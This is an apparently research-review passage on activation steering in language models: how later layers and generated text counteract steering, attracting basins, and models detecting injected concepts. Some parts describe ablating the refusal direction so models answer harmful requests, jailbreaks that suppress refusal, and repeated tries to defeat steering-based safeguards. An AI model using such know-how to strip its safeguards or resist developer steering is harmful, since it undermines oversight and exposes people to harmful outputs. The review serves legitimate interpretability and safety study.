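The evidence for a straight line is weaker than the evidence for standing opposition. Both new doses lie between doses that Ahmad and colleagues had used for fitting, so any smooth curve would fit fairly well there, and a quadratic curve cut the squared error about sixfold compared with the line. A threshold could also pass the test. If a component's contribution stayed flat from λ = 1 to λ = 0 and then rose steadily, a line fitted at 1, 0 and −1 would be off by about 8% of its range at the half doses. The researchers' own lines were off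 by a median of 9%. The counterweights they feature from Llama, Qwen and Mistral fit much better, with errors of at most 2.4%, so these three seem to respond nearly in proportion.

The measurements are also averages over 478 to 598 pairs of statements per model. If a component switched on sharply, but at a different dose for each pair, the average could still look like a smooth slope. So compensation may differ between prompts even if the average gain is fixed.

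The law mostly fails outside the natural range, which runs from λ = 1 to λ = −1. When the researchers pushed the core past the opposite verdict, with λ below −1, the later components' responses leveled off, and only 10 of the 68 directions stayed on their lines. They did not test λ above 1, which would strengthen the normal signal.

In the main experiment, the researchers used one true-or-false task and took measurements at a single token. For a second test, they used the name task in GPT-2 Small, where earlier work had identified the relevant heads. They varied two name movers and measured ten heads in later layers. Seven of the ten followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Head 10.7 had the largest gain in magnitude, at −0.89, and the next largest was −0.13.

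The backup heads fit the law less well. Five of the seven that the researchers could test had reliable gains, but these add up to only about −0.3. When Gong and colleagues removed all three name movers, the contribution of the eight backup heads rose by 1.11. The two experiments define a contribution differently and change different heads, so the gap doesn't refute the law, but the backup heads could also be responding in other ways.

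Gupta and colleagues hid the retrieval heads' output from selected backup heads but left it available to the rest of the network, and the backup heads hardly responded. They responded only when the output was missing everywhere, so something else in the network must have helped to trigger them. Suppression heads, by contrast, responded even when the researchers hid the output from them alone.

Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is too noisy to have a single mechanism. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the noise comes from ablation, which gives a different dose on each prompt. This is plausible, but they did not test it on the general text where the noise appeared. The dose is defined using a matching statement with the opposite verdict, which such text lacks.

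The two studies also conflict less over rescaling than their figures of 4.5% and 30% suggest, because Ahmad and colleagues accept that deleting a component shrinks the residual stream and that rescaling then has a real effect.

Standing opposition therefore accounts for a substantial part of self-repair, and perhaps most of it on the true-or-false task. But Ahmad and colleagues say that their results do not rule out components that are inactive in the intact model and respond only to an ablation, so the explanation is not yet complete.

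### What a fixed gain means for a clamp

Clamping a signal at one value gives every counterweight the same input from that signal on every prompt. Ahmad and colleagues show that, under their law, each counterweight's contribution then shifts by its gain times the difference between the clamped and normal values. The counterweights can stop opposing the signal, but they cannot recover the information that the clamp removed, so any of that information left in the output must have arrived by another route.

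If the law also holds for a push that strengthens a signal, the network weakens the push by a fixed share (37.5% in the example), and a stronger push can compensate. The network could cancel the push completely only if the direction already had no net effect on the answer, and such a direction would be a poor choice for steering.

Activation capping on a persona direction might fit this picture fairly well, because it moves a projection that has drifted too low back toward its usual range. The effect of steering with a large multiple of a direction is harder to predict, since it can push activations far outside the range where the law holds. Ahmad and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that a model partly recovers its refusals after an experimenter ablates the refusal direction because mechanisms that normally counteract refusal have nothing left to counteract.

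## What later layers do to a shifted activation

Ahmad and colleagues mostly kept a signal within its usual range, whereas steering often adds a large external vector. Later layers can shrink the resulting shift, carry it forward or turn it into something else.

Suppose a layer reads the activation h and adds f(h) to the residual stream. If an experimenter has added a vector δ to h, the layer adds f(h + δ) instead. After the layer, the steered and unsteered activations differ by

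δ + [f(h + δ) − f(h)]

The δ outside the bracket stays in the stream, and the bracket is the layer's response to that shift. A response of −δ cancels the shift, a response of zero leaves it unchanged, and a response perpendicular to δ adds a component in a new direction. If δ is (3, 0) and the response is (−1, 2), the shift becomes (2, 2), so the layer has removed a third of the original shift and added a component of size 2 in a perpendicular direction.

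### Correction by the next layer

Even without an intervention, a layer often partly cancels what the previous layer added to the residual stream. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what different layers add over about 100,000 tokens of text. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. The average was about −0.2 for adjacent layers, while layers further apart showed no such opposition. The pattern appeared in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, but not in GPT-2, the source of much of the evidence on backup heads.

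To check that the next layer was reacting to the previous layer, Patrawala and colleagues scaled the previous layer's contribution by a factor from zero to two before it reached the next layer. The next layer's opposition grew roughly linearly with the scale. When they removed the contribution entirely, the next layer sometimes produced output in the missing direction. Beyond double strength, the correction began to weaken, which they suggest may be why effective steering often needs very large vectors.

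Whether a push survives the next layer may also depend heavily on its direction. For a small push δ, the layer's response is approximately Jδ, where J is a matrix of slopes called the Jacobian. From J the researchers derived a set of perpendicular directions, each with a number λ for how much of a push along that direction the layer adds back along the same direction. A push of 1 becomes 1 + λ. Among the directions most present in the previous layer's output, λ clustered around −1, which erases the push completely, and around 0.5, which amplifies it by half. The researchers did not test steering vectors in this way, but they propose steering along directions that the next layer leaves unchanged.

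Small corrections by later layers could add up. If each of 16 layers removed 10% of the remaining shift, about 19% would be left at the end. A larger initial shift could still make up for the loss if the percentage removed stayed the same.

### Stable regions

Over many layers, the response to a push is often far from proportional. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took pairs of prompts that differed only in their last word, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "in". They recorded the last token's activation after the first layer for both prompts, A and B, and replaced it with a blend:

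A + α(B − A)

As α rose from 0 to 1, the activation after the last layer barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again. For prompts with similar endings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed steadily. Janiak and colleagues concluded that the residual stream contains stable regions, where changing the activation has little effect on the output, separated by sharp boundaries.

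Models with random weights showed almost straight lines. The jumps appeared during training and were sharper in larger models, up to the largest tested, which had 7 billion parameters. They were smoother when the researchers blended activations after the seventh layer instead of the first. Later layers may therefore flatten the effect of a steering vector less when it is added halfway through a model than when it is added near the start, because fewer layers remain.

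Resistance also depends on what the shift represents. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated activations at the second layer toward a chosen direction while keeping their length constant. They recorded the rotation angle at which the activation near the end of the network moved past a threshold. Their directions were differences of means for concepts such as gender, wealth and language. They compared pairs of these directions with mixtures of the two directions in each pair.

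If a model reacted only to the overall size of a push, adjusted for its sensitivity to each direction, a mixture of directions would break through at the same size as a single direction. The researchers summarized departures from this with an exponent p, which is 2 when there is no departure. When the model is equally sensitive to two directions, a push that mixes them equally must be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as a push along either one alone to break through.

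The median p was 2.3 for concept directions and about 2 for random ones. This small difference appeared in all six models tested and faded as the researchers rotated the directions away from the concepts. By the formula, a mixture of two concepts needs a push only about 5% larger than either concept alone, so steering along a cleanly identified concept should be slightly easier than steering along a blend. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim interpret the difference as error correction, which suppresses the noise from overlapping directions but lets real concepts through. They accept that the flat regions themselves could have another cause.

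### Attracting basins

A flat output could mean that later layers ignore a shift or that they actively shrink it. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, looked at what happens to the shift itself. Their spherical probe starts from an activation x and a perpendicular unit direction u, and follows a circle through activation space:

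γ(θ) = |x| (x̂ cos θ + u sin θ)

Here |x| is the length of x, and x̂ is x scaled to length 1. Every point on the circle has the same length as x, so only the direction changes. The researchers passed the points through one or more layers and measured how fast the output moved as θ changed. The layers squeeze neighboring activations together where the output moves slowly and pull them apart where it moves quickly. For example, if two activations enter a block 4 units apart and leave it 1 unit apart, the block has reduced the distance between them by three quarters.

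In Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, activations from ordinary text lay in slow areas. On a circle through two such activations, each lay in its own slow area, and a fast barrier separated the two areas. Finlayson and colleagues call the slow areas attracting basins because layers draw nearby activations together there and keep the basins apart.

To test whether this was specific to real activations, they generated synthetic ones with the same mean and covariances. Pairs of synthetic activations generally shared one basin, with no barrier between them. When a natural pair was compared with a synthetic pair, the natural pair had the higher barrier 94% to 98% of the time, depending on the model. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024), an earlier study of a smaller model, also found that activations assembled from SAE latents lacked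 the flat surroundings of real ones.

The layers also seem to move synthetic activations toward more natural regions. Natural activations usually get a little longer at each layer, but synthetic ones got shorter at many layers, which can happen only if the layer adds a vector that points partly against its input. When the researchers inserted synthetic activations partway through Llama, their growth gradually approached the natural rate. This is consistent with error correction, though many different activations could grow at the same rate. Even if an activation pushed out of one basin returned to a natural region, it could settle in a different basin.

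### Steering as a move between basins

If activation space has basins, later layers should shrink a small push but preserve a large one. Suppose unsteered activations sit at 0 along some direction, the center of a neighboring basin is at 10, the boundary is at 5, and each layer halves the distance to the nearer center. A push of 3 shrinks to 1.5, then 0.75, then 0.375. A push of 6 crosses the boundary and grows to 8, then 9, then 9.5. Doubling the push therefore makes the final shift about 25 times as large. If each layer multiplied the shift by a fixed gain instead, the final shift would only double. A much larger push could overshoot the new basin.

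Finlayson and colleagues looked for such basins along the refusal direction in Llama 3 8B Instruct. They mapped the activations at each token of the model's answers to "Why is the sky blue?" and "How do I poison someone?". Many tokens had two basins, one containing activations from the helpful answer and the other containing activations from the refusal. When the researchers moved the activation at the first token of the sky answer into the refusal basin, the model refused, and the activations at later tokens also fell in the refusal basin without being steered.

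The maps cover very few answers. The lasting refusal also doesn't show that the activation shift lasted, because once an answer opens with a refusal, its opening words would tend to lead the model to continue in the same way.

The researchers ran a larger test on language in Llama 3.1 8B. They took the vector from the average English activation to the average Chinese one at layer 16 and added it to activations from English text. Adding the vector at a fixed strength should stop short of the Chinese basin on some tokens and overshoot it on others, so they also chose a strength for each token that would land its activation at the slowest point of the neighboring basin. The table shows how often the model's top next-token prediction was Chinese, on 10,000 tokens of each kind of text.

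| How the strength was set | Wikipedia | Other web text |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, untuned | 59.2% | 58.6% |
| Fixed, tuned on Wikipedia | 68.1% | 74.8% |
| Chosen from the basin for each token | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| Best strength for each token, found by trial | 79.1% | 82.4% |

Choosing the strength from the basin closed 9% of the gap between the tuned strength and the best strength on Wikipedia, and 41% on other web text. The basins therefore help in choosing how hard to push, particularly on text unlike the tuning data. But most of the gap remains, so whether a push works depends on more than the location of the slowest point.

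### How far a push keeps its direction

As a steering vector travels through the network, it mixes with the responses of later layers. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train one vector per layer to improve a model's answers to math problems. They traced this mixing by adding each vector to the model and recording the resulting shift at every later layer and token.

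They compared the shift at each token with the average shift at the same layer. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the cosine similarity was at least 0.8 at the layer after the injection, decayed with depth, and rose again toward the end. It stayed above 0.3 throughout. Two random vectors in this model's residual stream would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so the shifts were much more aligned than random vectors would be. But at a cosine similarity of 0.3, only 9% of a shift's squared length lies along the direction of the average shift.

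These figures measure how consistent the shift is across tokens. They don't measure how much of the injected vector is left, because the average shift can change direction from layer to layer and cosine similarity ignores length. Sinii and colleagues also found that the shift soon became nearly perpendicular to the vectors they had trained for later layers, so a shift added at layer 5 does not simply become the vector trained for layer 15.

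By the last layer, the average shifts caused by vectors added at different depths had converged, with pairwise cosines of at least 0.75, except for the vector added at the last layer itself. Later layers can also increase a vector's effect. When the researchers added the next-to-last layer's vector after the final block instead of before it, accuracy fell, so the final block had been contributing to the gain.

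In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) traced which later components change the model's answer under refusal steering. An attention head computes scores, which determine how much it reads from each token, and values, which determine what it copies. The researchers steered three models while keeping either the scores or the values as they were without steering. Freezing the values reduced steering performance by 64%, compared with an average of 8.83% for freezing the scores. Hiding the steering vector from only the MLPs reduced performance by 45%.

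The small role of the scores has a simple explanation in this setup. The researchers added the same vector s, at strength α, to every token. If a head gives token i the weight aᵢ and copies through a matrix W, its output, leaving normalization aside, is

Σ aᵢ(hᵢ + αs)W = Σ aᵢhᵢW + αsW

because the weights add up to 1. The head passes on αsW wherever it attends. If an experimenter steers only one token and the head gives that token a weight of 0.05, the head passes on only a twentieth as much.

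Keeping the steered activations on only 8% to 11% of the connections between components recovered 85% of steering's effect on the model's token choices. Some attention heads counteracted the steering. One head in Gemma 2 2B appeared to remove harm-related concepts that steering had added.

### Patching one layer or all of them

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) tested whether inserting a natural activation at a single layer is enough to change the answer, as it should be if later layers simply carry the activation forward. The two tasks were putting verbs into the past tense with Qwen2.5-7B and translating English into Spanish with Llama 3.1 8B. Each prompt contained ten worked examples and a question. A shuffled version paired the same answers with the wrong examples, so the prompt no longer demonstrated the task.

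The researchers ran the model on the shuffled prompt and replaced the activation at its final token with the one from the correct prompt. They did this at one layer (layer 7 in Qwen, layer 8 in Llama) or at that layer and every later layer. They also tried a steering vector built from the average outputs of attention heads that carry the task. The score is the gain in the right answer's log-probability relative to a wrong answer's, divided by the gain from patching all remaining layers.

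| Change at the final token | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Correct activation at all remaining layers | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Correct activation at one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Steering vector at its working strength | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Steering vector at the size of the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Another task's steering vector, same length | 0.67 | −0.03 |
| Random direction, same length | 0.18 | −0.32 |

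The one-layer patch achieved less than 2% of the reference gain. The steering vector worked, but it was 77 times as long as the typical difference between the two prompts' activations in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. Steering therefore worked without recreating the activation the model normally has at that layer when it performs the task. In Qwen, another task's vector worked at least as well, so the direction was not specific to the task.

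Patching all remaining layers includes the last one, whose activation directly determines the first token of the answer. The all-layer patch was therefore almost certain to succeed, whatever the layers in between would have done, so the first two rows are not enough to conclude that later layers undo a one-layer patch.

Shih and colleagues also tested whether steering quickly produces a change that lasts without the vector. They added a vector v at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one, which left only the responses of the layers in between. In all 14 cases, across four tasks, the task-specific effect disappeared if the subtraction came early. The earliest layer at which they could subtract v and keep much of the effect ranged from 22 to 24 of 28 in Qwen and from 18 to 25 of 32 in Llama. The responses alone were therefore not enough to maintain the effect through most of the network.

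This is compatible with basins. In the example with centers at 0 and 10, a push of 6 grows to 9.5 after three layers, and subtracting 6 leaves 3.5, which is back on the original side of the boundary. The test is also hard to interpret if later layers have already canceled part of v. Subtracting all of v then pushes the activation in the opposite direction, which could hide an effect that v had already produced elsewhere.

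### Why a one-layer edit can be weak

An edit at one layer can fail because later layers move the activation back toward its original basin, which is self-repair. It can also fail without self-repair, either because later layers use information from tokens the experimenter did not edit or because the edit contained too little to change the answer.

The spherical probe and the blending experiments are the best evidence for correction. Correction does not seem to need other tokens, since Finlayson and colleagues found similar basins in the growth of activations when they removed all context except the beginning-of-text marker. Correction is a less obvious explanation for the one-layer patch's failure, because the patched activation came from a real run of the model and so was not an unnatural vector that needed repair. But it differed so little from the original that the two may have shared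 a basin. Shih and colleagues did not measure whether the difference shrank.

Unedited tokens are a more likely cause there. The patch changed only the final token, so the ten worked examples stayed shuffled. The researchers built their steering vectors from heads at layers 16 to 18 in Qwen and layer 13 in Llama, well after the patch. These heads could still attend to the shuffled examples and move information from them to the final token.

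Experiments on corrupted text also show that later layers draw on other positions. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) corrupted some of the tokens in a prompt and restored activations one position at a time. At the first layer of a small attention-only model, restoring a corrupted position mattered about 20 times as much as restoring a clean one. By the fourth or fifth layer, the clean positions mattered more, and larger pretrained models showed the same shift. These experiments corrupted the text, so they are only indirect evidence about steering.

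The task heads are in late layers, which also suggests that the edit was insufficient. At layer 7 or 8, the final token may not yet have received the information about which task to perform. If so, even a perfect copy of its activation could not supply that information. The small difference between the two prompts' activations at that point is consistent with this explanation. The steering vector that did work contained the outputs of heads from later layers.

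Another experiment by Shih and colleagues shows that a one-layer edit can succeed when the information is present and later layers use it. They trained a Qwen model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. One bit of the state depended on the order of the moves. At layer 12, they changed the internal representation of that bit at one token without changing the written text. The model then applied the next move to the edited state in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% after random edits of the same kind. The edit was only as large as the average difference between the two states, so later layers do not always absorb a change of natural size.

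If later layers correct the edit, a larger shift or the same edit repeated at several layers can overcome the correction, but a larger shift does little to make up for information the edit lacks. When a defense edits every token at its chosen layer, later layers have no unedited tokens to read from that layer. If the defense still has a weak effect, the cause is more likely to be correction or an edit that covers too little of what drives the behavior.

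## Models that correct themselves while being steered

A model can recover from steering while generating an answer even if its later layers don't cancel any of the steering vector. When steering causes a mistake, the mistake becomes part of the text, and the model can respond to it as it would to any other text.

### Pushing an answer off its topic

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models 38 everyday questions, such as how to calculate probability or fold a fitted sheet. They steered each answer toward an unrelated subject by adding the decoder direction of a randomly chosen SAE latent at one layer, at every generated token. They excluded latents that were already active in normal answers to the question, and latents with abstract labels. A judge model scored unsteered answers at about 90 out of 100. For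 each latent, the researchers set the steering strength so that the model's first attempts averaged about 30.

In one trial, Llama-3.3-70B answered a question about probability while being steered toward "body positions". It first wrote that the user should stand with feet together and count how many times they felt a "zap". Then it wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability fairly well. The judge gave the first attempt 0 and the second 75. The second attempt still contained a stray reference to Snell's law from optics, so the steering was still affecting the output.

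The researchers call this endogenous steering resistance. They counted a restart only when the model explicitly started over, and a recovery only when the last attempt scored higher than the first. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers and recovered in 3.8%, so about half of its restarts helped. The four smaller models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, each recovered in less than 1% of answers. No model restarted in 7,892 trials without steering. Steering the 70B model with vectors built from Wikipedia articles gave a recovery rate of 3.6%, so the effect does not depend on SAE latents.

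The self-correction rate depends on the setup. McKenzie and colleagues steered the 70B model at layer 33 of 80 because the recoveries were easier to interpret there, although the SAE came from layer 50. Another layer might give a lower rate. When they used the same strength for all latents, restarts were most common slightly below the average calibrated strength and became rarer at higher strengths as the output turned repetitive. The count also misses answers in which the model returns to the question without saying so. The researchers tried a second judge to find these, but it scored many answers highly in which a human rater saw little recovery.

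The comparison included only one model of this size, so its higher rate could have come from its size, architecture or training.

### What triggers a restart

The model might restart because its activations are abnormal or because it has written something irrelevant. To separate these causes, McKenzie and colleagues began new answers with the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered answers and let the model continue without steering. It restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, depending on the length of the inserted text, and about 95% of the restarts improved the answer. On the same questions, the steered model restarted in 2% to 3% of cases, and only about half of those restarts improved the answer.

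Off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, and steering seems to make recovery harder. The size of the difference is less certain because the researchers needed long off-topic passages to insert, so they left out questions on which the steered model had corrected itself early.

After a restart, the new on-topic words might be enough to keep the rest of the answer on topic. McKenzie and colleagues tested this on 447 recoveries by scoring the relevance of the text with the steering still on. Steered answers with no earlier text scored 8.7. When they first supplied on-topic text of matching length from an unsteered run, the steered continuation scored 30.4. Text the model wrote after correcting itself scored 54.5. Ordinary on-topic context accounts for about half of this 45.8-point gain.

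The other half could come from a mechanism that resists steering and is engaged by restarting. It could also arise because an explicit correction identifies the content to drop, which makes it more useful context than other on-topic text. The comparison also favors the natural corrections, because an answer counted as a recovery only if its later attempt had improved, while the continuations of the supplied text were not selected this way. The unexplained half is therefore weak evidence for a separate mechanism.

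The researchers looked for such a mechanism by comparing the activity of SAE latents on correctly matched questions and answers with their activity on shuffled pairs. They found 26 latents whose activity differed and switched them off during steering. In a separate experiment, they added an instruction to the prompt telling the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic.

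| Llama-3.3-70B under steering | Restarted | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| No other change | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| The 26 latents switched off | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Random latents of similar activity switched off | 7.9% | 4.2% |
| Self-monitoring instruction in the prompt | 31.7% | 14.8% |

Switching off the 26 latents prevented about a quarter of the restarts, so they contribute to the behavior, but most restarts still happened without them. About half of the latents were at least as active on matched pairs as on shuffled ones, so they are not simply detectors of off-topic text. On 20 new questions, switching them off lowered the recovery rate from 5.0% to 3.8%, or from about 12 answers to 9, which is too few to confirm the effect.

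The instruction quadrupled the number of restarts, but still only about half of them helped. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on synthetic examples of self-correction also made it restart more often, but its restarts were no more likely to succeed.

### Would a push toward safety meet the same resistance?

McKenzie and colleagues warn that the same behavior could interfere with steering meant to make a model safer. They did not test this, and they state on their project page that they used only benign steering, such as the push toward body positions.

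Even a low recovery rate could weaken a defense that relies on steering. If steering a model toward safe behavior failed independently on 3.8% of attempts, a user who tried 20 times would have about a 54% chance (1 − 0.962²⁰) of getting past it at least once. The user might also raise the failure rate by prompting the model to monitor itself.

However, steering toward an irrelevant topic is probably among the easiest kinds to correct. Advice about standing positions is plainly wrong in an answer about probability, whereas a model might normally write a polite refusal. McKenzie and colleagues excluded abstract latents because models struggle to recognize abstract steering as abnormal. Their example is a latent labeled as rejecting a user's request diplomatically, which is close to what a safety intervention would promote.

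Resistance also depends on whether the inserted text conflicts with what the model would otherwise write. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text into models' answers, arguing for or against a preference the model had stated consistently, such as indie games over blockbusters. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted 48.6% of the inserted reasoning that opposed its preference. All eight models resisted opposing text much more often than agreeing text. The measure itself explains part of this difference, because a model could resist agreeing text only by moving away from its own preference.

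If steered text works the same way, a model with good safety training would correct a push toward harm more often than a push toward safety. The reverse might happen once a conversation has drawn the model into a harmful persona, because a safe reply would then conflict with the preceding text and the model might return to the persona. A defense has to work in that situation, and experiments on ordinary questions would not show whether it does.

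Some direct evidence suggests that resistance depends on the content of the steering. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) built a steering vector from passages describing positive and negative emotional states. They gave OLMo-2-32B a tool that cleared an unexplained "adjustment" to its internals. The model used the tool on about 35% of turns under full-strength negative steering and 21% at half strength. It used the tool on only 4% to 5% of turns under positive steering and about 7% under random directions of the same length, so the strength of the steering cannot explain the difference. But the model had seen its own steered output before it chose, so it may again have been responding to text. The test also covered only one model.

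### Can a model detect the steering itself?

A model could in principle react to altered activations before it has written anything odd. Lindsey (2025) found in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that Claude models can sometimes report that a researcher has injected a concept into their activations, and name the concept.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, tested whether a model can detect steering without clues from steered text. They fixed the words of the first turn of a conversation and steered a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters only while it processed that turn. They then removed the vector and asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept. The only evidence of the injection was in the stored activations of the earlier tokens. The model gave "yes" a probability of 0.3%, which rose to 39.9% when the prompt included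 a document explaining how a model might detect such a change. With the document but no injection, the probability was 0.8%. The signal was strongest a few layers before the output and weakened in the last two or three, so a model that answers "no" may still carry information about the steering.

Llama-3.3-70B, the model that recovered most often from irrelevant steering, could also detect injections in a smaller replication. Its accuracy was 75% without the document and 38% with it, compared with 50% for guessing.

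Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced part of how Gemma 3 27B detects an injected vector. Features soon after the injection respond to the vector and suppress later features that would otherwise produce the answer "no". Ablating the model's refusal direction raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. An edit intended to change refusals can therefore also change how readily a model reports other edits.

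These reports may reflect a general sensitivity to anything unusual. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) told models in the prompt that they were obsessed with some concept, without changing their activations. Llama-3.1-70B often reported this as an injection, even when "prompt manipulation" was an available answer. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) likewise argue that models can detect that something is wrong without being able to identify the injected concept.

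Detecting steering does not by itself make a model resist it. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models to report injected concepts. The best, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, detected 95.5% of injections of concepts absent from its training, up from 7.9% before fine-tuning, with no false alarms. The researchers then steered five of the models toward wrong answers to factual questions. All five gave the intended wrong answer more often than their original versions did, by 4 to 25 percentage points.

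Part of this increase comes from the scoring. Under strong steering, the original models often produced garbled text, which counted as failed steering, while the fine-tuned models stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. Fine-tuning had also damaged the models in other ways. When the researchers steered the Qwen model toward complying with harmful requests, the fine-tuned version complied 32 to 36 points more often than the original. But without steering, it already complied with 23% of the requests, compared with 1% for the original, so most of the gap predated the steering. The experiment shows that a model can report steering without resisting it, but not that the ability to detect steering makes a model easier to steer.

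Detection and resistance are also only weakly related when researchers tamper with text instead of activations. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.08 across the models they tested. Models often returned to their own preference without identifying the inserted text as foreign, and sometimes identified it but followed it anyway.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa suggest that resistance to steering would need its own training objective, such as rewarding correct answers under active steering. McKenzie and colleagues also propose training under active steering, which their fine-tuning experiment did not include. A model trained this way might resist an attacker's steering, but also steering that its developers use as a safeguard.

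## When the chosen direction is wrong or is only one of several

Even when the model does not compensate for the intervention, steering can fail because the chosen direction captures only part of the concept or estimates it poorly. Refusal is the best-studied example. Researchers first found a single direction that controls it, and then found cases that this direction does not cover.

### Adding and removing the refusal direction

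In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted the mean activation on harmless requests from the mean activation on harmful ones at many layers and token positions, then kept the difference vector that best controlled refusal on separate prompts. Adding this vector at the layer it came from made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, when asked about the health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the vector's direction made the models answer many harmful requests they had refused, and hardly changed their scores on most general benchmarks.

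The researchers added the vector at one layer but removed the direction at every layer and token position, because later layers can write along it again. Suppose a head at layer 10 writes 2 along the direction and a head at layer 20 writes 3. Ablating only at layer 15 removes the 2, but the head at layer 20 may still write its usual 3. The projection is then nonzero again, even though no later component has compensated for the ablation.

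Even this complete ablation worked unevenly. On a standard set of harmful requests, the edited Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers 79.9% of the time without a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) and 22.6% with its default one. The figures for Llama-2 70B were 62.9% and 4.4%, while the Qwen models behaved about the same either way. Llama-2's system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, but further analysis by Arditi and colleagues suggested that the prompt's content did not fully explain the difference. Written instructions may produce refusals partly through mechanisms that don't depend on the ablated direction.

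Arditi and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof and leave open what the direction means, since it could represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. According to the summary in *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues later found a harmfulness direction at the request itself and a separate refusal direction at the tokens after it. Some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) suppressed refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful.

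### Different kinds of refusal

Models also decline harmless requests, such as questions that lack necessary information or assume that the model has a body. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 sets of prompts that models decline, some about safety and some not. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular.

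Ablating one direction therefore leaves much of another. If an activation lies along w and an experimenter removes v, the share of its projection on w that remains is

1 − cos²(v, w)

Ablating a direction that has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the correct one leaves 75% of the correct direction's squared length. When Joad and colleagues ablated the safety direction at every layer, refusals of harmful requests largely disappeared, but the refusal rate for four kinds of request unrelated to safety stayed at roughly 30% to 50%.

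Adding the directions revealed almost none of this variety. Each of the 11 raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests with nearly the same trade-off, and the choice of direction mainly affected the wording of the refusal. Perhaps every addition moved the activation into the same refusal basin. Joad and colleagues also found a core of SAE latents shared by many kinds of refusal, along with others specific to one kind. A successful addition is therefore weak evidence that a behavior depends on one direction. An approximate direction may be enough for a defense that adds refusal, but removing a harmful behavior requires targeting everything that produces it.

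*From Behavior to Mechanism* shows the same difference between adding and removing a direction for a harmless behavior. When a question involved conflicting values, Llama-3.3-70B often asked the user for clarification instead of answering. Adding the direction for this behavior at layer 40 raised the rate of clarifying questions from 40% to 86%, and subtracting it at the same strength lowered the rate to zero. In a separate test, ablating the direction at all 80 layers reduced clarifying questions from 21 to 9 of 50 prompts in one half of the data and from 23 to 5 in the other. Ablating a random direction instead left the counts at 19 and 23.

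A second direction could explain the surviving cases, but some might also be due to imprecise estimation. The directions estimated from the two halves of the data had a cosine similarity of 0.82. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, each estimate has a squared cosine of about 0.82 with the direction they share. By the formula above, ablating either estimate leaves about 18% of the projection on that shared direction.

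### Concept cones

A difference of means gives one direction per layer and token position, so it cannot show how many others would work. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used optimization to search for directions that raise refusal when added and lower it when ablated, without changing the answers to harmless requests.

They found whole families of such directions, which they call concept cones. A cone consists of all vectors of the form

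r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one above 0

where the basis vectors b₁ to b_N have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. With two basis vectors, the cone is the quarter of a plane between them. Every direction in the cone should control refusal. The coefficients cannot be negative because a negative one would push against refusal along that basis vector.

Wollschläger and colleagues found cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The least effective directions in a cone became weaker as the cone's dimension grew. They weakened more slowly in larger Qwen models, which have wider residual streams.

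### Why perpendicular directions can affect each other

A five-dimensional cone does not imply five separate mechanisms. Ablating b₁ leaves the projection on b₂ unchanged at that layer because the two are perpendicular, but the next layer can read b₁ and write to b₂. Suppose an activation has a projection of 4 on v and 1 on a perpendicular direction w, and the next layer adds half of the projection on v to the projection on w. The projection on w then rises to 1 + 2 = 3. If an experimenter ablates v first, the layer adds nothing and the projection on w stays at 1, two thirds lower than it would have been.

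Wollschläger and colleagues tested two refusal directions in Gemma 2 2B, the usual mean-difference direction and a second one perpendicular to it. Ablating either direction reduced the cosine similarity between later activations and the other direction. Two perpendicular refusal directions may therefore be two stages of one process.

This led them to a stricter criterion, representational independence. Directions λ and μ are representationally independent if, at every layer l,

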